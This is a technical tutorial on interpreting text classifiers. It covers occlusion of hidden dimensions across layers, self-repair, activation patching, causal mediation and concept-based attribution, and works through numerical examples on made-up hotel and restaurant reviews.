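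By the middle layers, attention has mixed information from different sentences, so this link to a place in the text is weaker. But the coordinates may be closer to the decision. Haider and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the coordinates' values for different classes overlap heavily in the early layers and start to separate around layers 5 and 6.

With a linear head, the scores at the pooled vector are an exact breakdown of the logit, but they don't show how the network built that vector. Suppose the classifier pools by taking the vector at the front marker. After the last layer, every coordinate at the other 19 positions scores exactly zero, even at the complaint's seven tokens, although deleting the complaint raises the logit by 1.5. Those positions affect the logit through earlier layers, where attention can still carry information from them to the marker.

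*The Hydra Effect* uses the terms "total effect" and "direct effect" from causal inference. A dimension score is a total effect because it includes the responses of all later layers to the replacement. The direct effect is the effect of the replacement when the analyst holds the outputs of all later blocks at their original values. For a coordinate at the front marker, with no normalization before the head, the direct effect is $w_i(h_i - v)$. If the coordinate is 0.6 after layer 6 and its head weight is 0.5, replacing it with zero has a direct effect of 0.3. A dimension score of 0.1 would mean that changes in later blocks offset 0.2 of this, while a score of 0.5 would mean that they added 0.2. The two effects are equal at the pooled vector.

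### Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's experiments

Li and colleagues compared dimension scores across layers in 2016, before transformers. They defined the importance of dimension $d$ as

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)},$$

where $E$ is a set of examples, $S(e,c)$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label $c$, and $\neg d$ means that dimension $d$ is zero. With this order of subtraction, harm is positive.

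The experiments used small four-layer networks trained on eight tasks: part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, phrase chunking, and predicting a word's prefix, suffix, sentiment, shape and frequency. For the first three, the input also included neighbouring words. Each word was represented by a 50-dimensional pretrained embedding, from either word2vec or GloVe, and the two intermediate layers had 50 hidden units each.

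With word2vec, some tasks shared important dimensions. Part-of-speech tagging and chunking both relied on dimension 34, for example. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Only when they removed both did importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions. Here are some of the test results with GloVe:

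| Training | Part of speech | Named entities | Word shape | Error on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 dimensions | 91.2% | 95.4% | 25.6% | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 91.5% | 95.4% | 25.9% | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 91.4% | 95.9% | 25.0% | 0.413 |
| All 50, with dropout | 85.7% | 95.3% | 24.0% | 0.861 |

Removing both dimensions changed accuracy by 0.6 points or less on all seven classification tasks, and accuracy rose slightly on six of them. On the eighth task, predicting a word's frequency, the error grew by 18%, although Li and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't drop. The increase fits what the two dimensions seem to encode, since word frequency accounted for 55% of the variance in dimension 31 and 27% in dimension 26.

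The high score for dimension 31 shows that the trained network used it, but the retrained networks learned the tasks without it. Retraining therefore can't explain a decision the original classifier made. Part of the score may also come from replacing the dimension's value with zero. If common words have large values in dimension 31, zero is far from its normal range, as it was for coordinate 305 of the hotel review.

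Importance was also more even in higher layers. On part-of-speech tagging, a few input dimensions had high scores, while scores in the later layers were lower and closer together. Li and colleagues inferred that the final decision is less sensitive to a change in any one unit in those layers. But the layers differed in training as well as depth, since the input dimensions came from general-purpose embeddings and the hidden units were trained on the task. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, also spread importance more evenly, so the pattern depends on the training method too.

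### Importance in deeper transformers

Transformers don't follow this pattern consistently. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions in the layer outputs significantly disrupts six BERT-family models, although this changes less than 0.0001% of their parameters. The cause appears to be unusually large scaling factors and biases that affect the same dimension throughout the network. GPT-2 and three other transformers also have such dimensions, but the damage from disabling them varies.

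*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports a parallel to the GloVe result. In BERT-base, the sizes of dimensions 308 and 381 track how often a token occurred in the pretraining data much more closely than the sizes of random dimensions do. For dimension 381, this correlation is close to zero in the first and last layers and high in the middle, and disabling the dimension does the most damage where the correlation is high. Disabling dimension 308 does the most damage where the correlation is low, so a dimension can matter most in the layers where its apparent meaning is hardest to detect.

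Both papers disabled weights that act on every text, a far bigger intervention than replacing one coordinate in one review. But Rudman and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion for the end of the network, since a single coordinate was enough to nearly match a fine-tuned GPT-2 classifier. An analyst can check whether importance spreads out in a given classifier by measuring, for example, the share of the total absolute score that belongs to the top ten coordinates in each layer. For stream coordinates, that share applies only to the basis in which the network stores them.

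### When later layers make up for a removal

A dimension in an early or middle layer can have a low score because later layers respond to the replacement by restoring part of the output. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* reports the best-known experiment, on a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. For 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer. A later attention layer often raised this logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower it, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a direct contribution of 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

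The size of the removed contribution predicted the response best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Early layers showed no such regularity. Removing an early layer changed the output a lot, but almost entirely through its effect on later computation, so an analyst can't correct early-layer scores by dividing them by 0.3.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

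Some of this is a side effect of normalization. Many transformers divide the final stream vector by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. If removing a contribution makes the vector shorter, the division makes everything that remains larger. Let $S$ be the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it. The logit then changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

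where $\Delta d$ is the change in the direct effect. Suppose the hotel classifier normalizes in this way and its head has no constant. If removing a contribution of 0.4 makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.05, the logit changes by 0.05 × 2.1 − 1.05 × 0.4 = −0.315, so the score is 0.315 instead of 0.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend avoiding replacement by zero, which can change the vector's length the most, or keeping the divisor fixed during the occlusion.

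### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair makes a score too low in some cases but not others. Suppose neuron A adds 1.0 to the logit and a later neuron B, responding to A, subtracts 0.7. Removing A also removes B's response, so the logit falls by 0.3. That is A's correct net effect, because B offsets part of A's contribution in every normal run. Now suppose B is inactive in normal runs and adds 0.7 only when A is missing. Removing A again lowers the logit by 0.3, but this score understates A's normal contribution of 1.0.

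Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested which of these accounts fits better. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons from normal, through neutral, to reversed, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should contribute little until some threshold and then jump. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of these were counterweights, whose support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. The lines also predicted measurements at intermediate strengths that were not used to fit them, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending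 on the model.

In this task, renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change, much less than expected from Rushing and Nanda's figure, although the two studies measured different things. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The task is at least close to text classification, since the model picks one of two labels.

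*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same kind of behaviour to dormant backups. In the name-completion task, removing GPT-2 small's three main heads changes the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues score each remaining head twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

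Ahmad and colleagues found on the same task that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues measure growth between only two states of the network, so their result is compatible with both accounts. For a hidden dimension, an analyst can try several replacement values between the original and a neutral one. A roughly straight line across these values suggests a counterweight, while a flat stretch followed by a bend suggests a backup. In either case, rescoring the other dimensions after removing this one shows which of them share its role.

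A model can start responding to an occlusion in the next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's update tends to reverse part of the update before it. The average cosine similarity between adjacent updates was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When they removed a layer's update, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the removed update, most strongly in early layers. Scores taken after layers 5 and 6 can therefore differ because layer 6 removes part of what layer 5 added. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, and the researchers did not test BERT.

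In a related experiment on BERT, though, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one layer and trained new classifiers to detect it in later layers. For the first seven layers, these classifiers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual, so much of the information was available again. In *LEACE* (2023), erasing the same kind of information barely affected BERT's word predictions before layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11, even though simple classifiers detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. Later layers may have rebuilt what was missing, but both methods remove only information that a linear classifier can detect, so some part-of-speech information may have survived in another form.

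### What a layer reveals about the input

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, instead used hidden vectors to decide which input tokens to mask. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small network to predict, from the hidden vectors up to a given layer, which tokens the classifier can do without. It replaces those tokens' embeddings with a learned vector and runs the classifier again. The network learns to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the classifier's output close to the original.

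DiffMask addresses a weakness in searching for the smallest sufficient input. Suppose a network's task is to determine whether the sequence 8, 8, 3, 1, 3, 9 contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer, so the search keeps one 8 and discards the 1, although a network that solves the task reliably must have counted both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. In their version of the task, DiffMask kept every token when given only the embeddings, but kept exactly the 8s and the 1 when given the next layer's vectors.

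De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to a twelve-layer BERT sentiment classifier. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens left its F1 score about the same (38.3%, against 37.9% without masking). The classifier could do without the special markers at the start and end of the text as inputs, but their hidden vectors were the most important. They suggest that attention gathers information from the sentence at these markers. In the top layers, DiffMask could replace the vectors at almost all other positions. For a similar classifier of hotel reviews, an analyst who occluded only the vectors at the complaint's own words in a late layer could easily conclude that the complaint had no effect.

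DiffMask does not score individual hidden dimensions. It also depends on what a separately trained network can predict from the hidden vectors, and the classifier's later layers may use those vectors differently.

### Occluding chunks and then sentences

In some classifiers for long documents, hidden vectors can be traced to specific passages until late in the computation. *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents* (Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem, 2024) studies two classifiers that predict whether the Supreme Court of India accepted or rejected a case. A transformer first encodes each 512-token chunk separately, so each chunk vector depends only on the text of that chunk. A recurrent network then combines the chunk vectors and predicts the outcome.

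Prasad and colleagues first replace one whole chunk vector at a time with zeros. This avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates, because a vector of zeros stays the same under any rotation. They measure how much the loss rises for the class the full model predicted, rescale these changes so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and add 0.01. Next they mask each sentence inside a chunk, measure the change in loss again, and multiply it by the chunk's score. Finally, they rescale the results to put all the sentences on one scale.

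Here is a made-up case in which the model gives "accepted" a probability of 0.70:

| Chunk hidden | Probability of "accepted" | Rise in loss | Chunk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.34 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.65 | +0.07 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

If masking a sentence in chunk 1 raises the loss by 0.20, its product is 0.20 × 1.01 = 0.20. A sentence in chunk 2 that raises the loss by 0.40 ranks lower, because its product is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chunk 3 counts against the decision and has a larger effect than chunk 2, but everything in it gets a product near zero, so the method can't show the strongest opposing evidence.

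The sentence-level loss doesn't measure a sentence's effect on the final decision, because it comes from the chunk transformer's own prediction, which the recurrent network doesn't use. A sentence could change that prediction a lot and hardly affect the part of the chunk vector that matters for the outcome. Measuring this effect directly would take little extra computation, since the transformer already processes the chunk again for every masked sentence. The analyst could pass the new chunk vector to the recurrent network and record the change in the final logit.

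For the evaluation, five legal experts had each marked and ranked the passages that best explained the outcomes of the same 56 cases. Prasad and colleagues compared the selected sentences with these passages and with the output of an older occlusion method. Averaged over the experts, the scores for overlap in single words (ROUGE-1, out of 100) were:

| Length of explanation | Older method, XLNet model | Two-stage method, XLNet model | Two-stage method, LEGAL-BERT model |
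|---|---|---|---|
| Full selection | 44.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Top 512 words | 40.0 | 40.6 | 37.2 |
| Top 256 words | 29.8 | 32.9 | 30.7 |

The first two rows use the experts' three highest ranks, and the last row uses only the highest. On the XLNet model, the two-stage method did better on average at every length, though it did worse for two of the five experts at 512 words.

These numbers measure agreement with lawyers. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether removing the selected sentences changed the prediction, and they did not compare the selection with random sentences of the same length. They also did not test whether multiplying the two scores works better than using the sentence scores alone. The LEGAL-BERT model predicts outcomes better than the XLNet model, yet its explanations overlap less with the experts' passages. Prasad and colleagues suggest that LEGAL-BERT uses sentences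 that help its predictions but were not marked by the experts. If so, the lower overlap could accurately reflect how the model makes its predictions.

### Which layer to choose

The right layer depends on the question:

| Question | What to occlude | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which coordinates did the head use? | Coordinates of the pooled vector | The scores don't identify the text behind them |
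| Does the classifier use this neuron at this word? | The neuron, at that position | Later layers may compensate, and the information may come from another sentence |
| By which layer has the complaint's information moved elsewhere? | All vectors at the complaint's positions, one layer at a time | Replacing whole vectors is a large change |
| Did the complaint affect the decision? | The sentence itself | No layer to choose, but also no information about the mechanism |

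For the second and third questions, one layer is rarely enough. In a twelve-layer classifier, a reasonable start is to compute scores after layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, keeping the output, positions and type of replacement the same. If the replacement is the dataset mean, the analyst should compute a separate mean for each layer. The analyst should choose the layers, like the output and the sentence splits, before looking at any scores.

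Scores from different layers shouldn't be added. If layer 2 writes 0.8 into coordinate 212 at the front marker and no later layer uses or changes it, zeroing the coordinate after any one of layers 3 to 12 lowers the logit by the same 0.4. Those ten scores would sum to 4.0, although the full logit is only 2.1.

Each score should come with the coordinate's value at that layer. Suppose replacing coordinate 212 at the front marker with its mean gives scores of +0.05, +0.10, +0.35 and +0.30 after layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. If the coordinate is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 above its mean at those layers, multiplying by the head weight of 0.5 gives these scores. The early scores are then low because the network had not yet written most of the value. But if the coordinate is already 0.6 above its mean after layer 3, its direct effect there is 0.30, and the changes that the replacement causes in later layers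 must have offset 0.25 of it to give a score of 0.05.

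## Tracing a sentence's effect through the hidden dimensions

Every run in a leave-one-out analysis computes a pooled vector before its logit. An analyst who saves these vectors can calculate how much each sentence changed each coordinate. For the hotel review, the four runs used to score the three sentences also provide all 2,304 of these changes.

### The sentence-by-dimension table

Let $p$ be the pooled vector for the full text and $p^{(-i)}$ the pooled vector without sentence $i$. Removing the sentence shifts the vector by

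$$d_i = p - p^{(-i)}.$$

With a linear head, the constant cancels in the sentence score:

$$S_i = (w \cdot p + b) - (w \cdot p^{(-i)} + b) = w \cdot d_i = \sum_j w_j d_{ij}.$$

Each term $w_j d_{ij}$ is the part of sentence $i$'s score that passes through dimension $j$. In a table of these terms with a row for each sentence and a column for each dimension, each row sums exactly to that sentence's score. This holds however complicated the earlier layers are, because only the step from the pooled vector to the logit has to be linear. If a row sum differs from the sentence score by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake, such as saving the vector before a final normalization.

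Matching the column sums to the dimension scores requires stronger assumptions. Column $j$ sums to $w_j \sum_i d_{ij}$, whereas the dimension score is $w_j(p_j - v_j)$. Both equal $w_j(p_j - p_j^{\varnothing})$ if two assumptions hold. The first is that the pooled vector is the empty-text vector $p^{\varnothing}$ plus one fixed contribution per sentence, and deleting a sentence removes only its contribution. The second is that the replacement value $v_j$ is $p_j^{\varnothing}$. If either fails, the two quantities can match only by coincidence.

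### An example with three sentences

Suppose a restaurant review reads, "The food was superb, though we waited an hour. The music was loud. We went on a Tuesday." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the pooled vector has three coordinates, the head's weights are $(1, -1, 0.4)$ and its constant is −2. An empty text gives the vector $(0, 0, 5)$. The sentences contribute, in order, $(3, 1, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, so the full review has the vector $(3, 2, 5)$ and a logit of $3 - 2 + 2 - 2 = 1$.

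| Sentence | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and wait | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Music | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

Replacing each hidden dimension's value with its empty-text value gives dimension scores of 3, −2 and 0, the same as the column sums. These scores total +1, which is the full review's logit minus the empty text's logit of 0.

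The first sentence's score of +2 combines +3 through dimension 1, presumably from the food, and −1 through dimension 2, presumably from the wait. The analyst couldn't recover this split from the sentence and dimension scores alone. A table with the rows $(2, 0, 0)$, $(1, -2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ has the same row and column sums, but in that classifier the music sentence would supply all of dimension 2's negative effect and some of dimension 1's positive effect.

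If we instead replace the coordinates with zero, the scores of dimensions 1 and 2 stay the same, because their empty-text values are already zero, but dimension 3 scores $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. This coordinate is 5 for any text, so it adds a constant 2 to the logit, which the head's constant of −2 cancels. The score correctly describes the effect of setting the coordinate to zero, but it can't be traced to any sentence.

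A column of zeros doesn't prove that a coordinate is constant, because two sentences may repeat the same information. One can tell these cases apart by comparing the coordinate's value with its value for the empty text, or by deleting the two sentences together.

### When contributions don't add up

Averaging is enough to break additivity. Suppose a classifier gives each sentence a logit and averages them. Logits of 6, −3 and 0 average to 1. Deleting the neutral sentence raises the average to 1.5, so that sentence gets a score of −0.5 even though its logit is 0.

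In general, if sentence $i$ has the logit $s_i$ and the average over $n$ sentences is $\bar{s}$, its leave-one-out score is

$$S_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{n - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives 2.5, −2 and −0.5. The scores always sum to zero because they measure each sentence against the average. The same formula applies to every coordinate of an averaged vector, so every column of the table also sums to zero, however heavily the head relies on that dimension.

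The −0.5 is a real effect, because this classifier gives a higher logit without the sentence, but it doesn't mean that "We went on a Tuesday" contains a criticism. If the analyst still divides by three after deleting a sentence, the scores become 2, −1 and 0. Replacing the sentence with the same number of mask tokens would have roughly this effect in a classifier that averages over tokens, although the masks contribute vectors of their own. Deleting a sentence has a similar side effect in attention, where the weights at each position sum to one, so the other sentences get more weight.

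One extra run, on an empty text, can reveal that sentence effects aren't additive. The hotel review's sentence scores of +0.9, +1.4 and −1.5 sum to +0.8, but its logit is 2.1 and the empty text's is 0.3, a difference of 1.8. The dimension scores measured against the empty text must sum to 1.8, so the sentence effects can't sum to the dimension score in every column. Matching totals would be weaker evidence of additivity, because gaps in different columns can cancel.

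Shapley values can close the gap in each column. The analyst saves the pooled vector for all eight subsets of the hotel review's sentences, computes the Shapley values separately for each coordinate, and multiplies them by the head's weights. Each column then sums exactly to the dimension score against the empty text, and the rows sum to the earlier Shapley values of +1.18, +1.78 and −1.17. The leave-one-out table is still the better choice for a question about deleting one sentence, and it should be reported with the gap in each column.

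### Restoring a dimension after removing a sentence

The restoration test checks by experiment how much of a sentence's effect passes through chosen dimensions. The analyst runs the full text and saves its hidden values, runs the text without the sentence, then repeats that second run with the chosen coordinates set back to their saved values. If $z$ is the original logit, $z^{-}$ the logit without the sentence and $z^{r}$ the logit after restoration, the recovered share is

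$$R = \frac{z^{r} - z^{-}}{z - z^{-}}.$$

Removing the first sentence of the restaurant review changes the vector to $(0, 1, 5)$ and lowers the logit from 1 to −1. Here is what restoration does:

| Restored | Logit | Share of lost logit recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0% |
| Dimension 1 | 2 | 150% |
| Dimension 2 | −2 | −50% |
| Dimension 3 | −1 | 0% |
| Dimensions 1 and 2 | 1 | 100% |

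Restoring dimension 1 recovers more than was lost because it brings back the praise without the complaint about the wait. Restoring dimension 2 brings back only the complaint, which moves the logit further from its original value.

For the pooled vector, each share is the table entry divided by the sentence score, $w_j d_{ij} / S_i$, so the test gives no information beyond the table. It becomes informative in an earlier layer, where the remaining layers can amplify the restored value, counteract it or be unaffected by it.

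The shares are unstable when the sentence score is small. If a sentence adds 2.0 through one dimension and subtracts 1.9 through another, its score is 0.1, and restoring the first dimension recovers 2,000% of that score. For the Tuesday sentence, the share is undefined. Changes in the logit should therefore appear alongside the percentages.

Deletion also complicates restoration at individual text positions. Without the staff sentence, the word "rate" in the hotel review moves from position 15 to position 8, and the deleted words have no positions to restore. A replacement of the same length, such as "The rate was really very fair.", avoids this because it has seven tokens, like the complaint it replaces, so every position still has a counterpart. However, the comparison then measures the effect of the complaint's unfavourable opinion rather than the effect of the whole complaint.

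### Mediation analysis and activation patching

Causal mediation analysis provides a general vocabulary for this test. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to the neurons and attention heads of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is called the mediator.

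In a text classifier, removing a sentence is the treatment and a hidden dimension is the mediator. The total effect is the sentence score. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen dimension, and the direct effect is the part that doesn't. This direct effect is different from the direct effect of a dimension, which bypasses later blocks. The first restaurant sentence has a total effect of 2, which is the sum of an indirect effect of 3 through dimension 1 and a direct effect of −1.

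Vig and colleagues studied how gender stereotypes affect a language model's prediction of the next word. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but gave the neuron its value from the "man" version. A researcher can run a network on both versions of a sentence, so neither outcome has to be estimated from other cases, as one would be in a drug trial, where the same patient can't be observed both with and without the drug.

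The restoration test is a form of activation patching, which replaces hidden values with values from another run. Zhang and Nanda use the same score, the recovered share, for logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching detects only what differs between the two inputs.

They also distinguish restoring a value from corrupting it. Corruption starts with the full text and gives the component its value from the text without the sentence. Restoration tests whether the component is sufficient to recover the output, while corruption tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the output. Suppose a sentence switches on neurons A and B, each from 0 to 1, and a later unit adds $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ to the logit. Removing the sentence lowers the logit by 1. Restoring A alone recovers nothing, because B is still off, but corrupting A alone lowers the logit by 1. If the later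 unit instead adds $\min(1, A + B)$, restoring either neuron recovers everything and corrupting either loses nothing. Running only one of these tests could therefore miss both neurons.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the difference between the two tests. Let $z(a, m)$ be the logit when the network runs on text $a$ and the component has its value from text $m$. With F for the full text and R for the text with the sentence removed, the corruption effect minus the restoration effect is

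$$I = z(F,F) - z(R,F) - z(F,R) + z(R,R).$$

This interaction is 1 when both neurons are required and −1 when either is enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is zero when the rest of the computation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Both tests therefore give the same result for the pooled vector under a linear head. In earlier layers, the interaction is limited by how much the component changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the later computation curves.

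Restoring an attention head's value and corrupting it are two tests that can rank heads differently. When the two prompts differed by one word, singular in one and plural in the other, the tests' rankings correlated at 0.996. On the name-completion task with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. One head ranked first in the restoring test, with an effect of 2.575, but twelfth in the corrupting test, with an effect of 0.294. Deleting a whole sentence usually changes a text more than swapping one word, so an analyst should expect interactions and run both tests.

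The small interactions also help explain why Vig and colleagues (2020) found, surprisingly, that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect in GPT-2. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the definitions of these effects guarantee this only for linear models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that one of the datasets in the 2020 study changes only a pronoun, which keeps the interaction small.

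The names that mediation analysis gives to restoration and corruption swap if the analyst treats adding the sentence, rather than removing it, as the treatment. Analysts can avoid confusion by stating which text the network ran on and which text supplied the inserted value.

### Effects that depend on other parts

In the layers below the pooled vector, as with occlusion, the separate effects of several components may not add up to their joint effect, so the analyst has to restore a group of dimensions together. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 attention heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by 3.68, less than the roughly 4.8 from corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task. The other heads raised the margin by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was corrupted.

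In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a component's measured effect stays the same after an earlier component changes. They allow the components' joint effect on the output to be any polynomial of degree three or less. When the components are linearly related, patching one at a time can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this space of polynomials with two components, or 71.4% with five.

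Kadu and colleagues' direct test adds two runs. They change the earlier component, then measure the later one's effect again by switching its output between the same two values as before. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads is unresolved. The test also sets the later head's output directly, so it misses any change that the earlier head would have caused in that output.

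The same test works with a sentence in place of the earlier component. If switching a neuron between two fixed values changes the logit by 0.5 in the full review and by 0.1 without the complaint, then 0.5 isn't a general measure of the neuron's importance. When the two values come from the full and shortened reviews, running each review with each value gives the four runs in the formula for $I$.

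*reward-lens* (2026), a library for reward models, which score a language model's answers, checks for unnatural values during patching. It measures a patched activation's distance from ordinary ones, allowing for the usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. That limit is reasonable for one coordinate but far too low for a whole vector. If 768 coordinates follow a bell curve, an ordinary vector lies about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ from the mean. The library also classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, but an effect's size alone doesn't show that it is spurious.

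Even a recovered share of 100% wouldn't show that the restored dimensions are the only explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) emphasizes that other components may be equally sufficient, and recommends testing both restoration and corruption.

### COCKATIEL: from coordinates to concepts

A table with 768 columns is hard to read, and its columns, though not its row sums, depend on the basis. Grouping the coordinates into a few directions can make the table easier to read. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers can test single coordinates without extra tools, but need a separate method to find directions that don't line up with them.

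COCKATIEL finds such directions, which it treats as concepts, and connects them to both the output and the text. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted it from a method for image classifiers. COCKATIEL has three steps.

**Find the concepts.** The analyst collects excerpts from texts that the classifier assigns to one class. These can be whole texts, clauses, or sentences of at least six words. The classifier turns each excerpt into a vector at its last hidden layer, and the vectors form the rows of a matrix $A$. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

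$$A \approx U W^{\top}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a direction in the hidden layer, and each row of $U$ lists how strongly the concepts are present in one excerpt. Because $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries, the concepts can only add to one another in the reconstruction. The hidden values must also be nonnegative, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the classification head in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

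**Rank the concepts.** The analyst multiplies the entries of $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the hidden vectors, and passes them to the rest of the classifier. Jourdan and colleagues score concept $k$ with the total Sobol index,

$$S_{T_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all masks except } M_k)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output and $M_k$ is the random number for that concept. The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other mask is fixed, so it includes the concept's interactions with the others.

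Under a linear head, this index has a simple form for a single text. If removing concept $k$ completely would lower the logit by $e_k$, then $S_{T_k} = e_k^2 / \sum_m e_m^2$. In the restaurant example, with each of the three dimensions as a concept, the masks pull values towards zero, so the effects are 3, −2 and 2, and the indices are about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24. Squaring removes the sign, so the indices don't show that dimension 2 counts against the class. Dimension 3 also gets as much importance as dimension 2, even though it is constant across texts. An analyst who uses this ranking should also report signed effects and check which concepts vary between texts.

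**Connect the concepts to the text.** The analyst occludes one word or clause, computes the hidden vector again, and measures how much each concept's strength falls:

$$\phi(k, i, j) = U_i^k - \tilde{U}_{i-j}^k.$$

Here $i$ is the excerpt, $j$ is the occluded part, and $\tilde{U}$ is the concept strength after occlusion. The concepts in $W$ stay fixed. This is occlusion with a concept's strength as the output instead of a class score.

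The printed formula fits each concept separately, so it can count the same activity more than once when concepts overlap. Fitting the concepts jointly avoids this. Suppose the concepts are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and a word changes the hidden vector from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$. A joint fit gives the concepts strengths of 2 and 0, while separate fits give 2 and 1.

COCKATIEL's scores for words are in units of concept strength, not logits, so a word can strongly raise an important concept without having much net effect on the decision. With a linear head, the analyst can convert them. If $u_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $W_k$ its direction and $r$ the part of the hidden vector that the concepts don't reproduce, the sentence score is

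$$S_i = \sum_k (w \cdot W_k)\left(u_k - u_k^{(-i)}\right) + w \cdot \left(r - r^{(-i)}\right).$$

The terms of the sum are the entries of a sentence-by-concept table. The last term belongs in its own column because it shows how much of the sentence's effect the concepts do not account for.

### The original tests

Jourdan and colleagues first compared concepts with human annotations. They trained RoBERTa to predict whether a beer review's overall rating was above 3, then used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.0, against 40.9 for ConRAT, the best of the earlier methods. Its precision was lower (40.6% against 43.8%), but its recall was higher (58.4% against 39.7%). These scores are biased upward because Jourdan and colleagues searched the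 annotated reviews for the concept that best matched each aspect.

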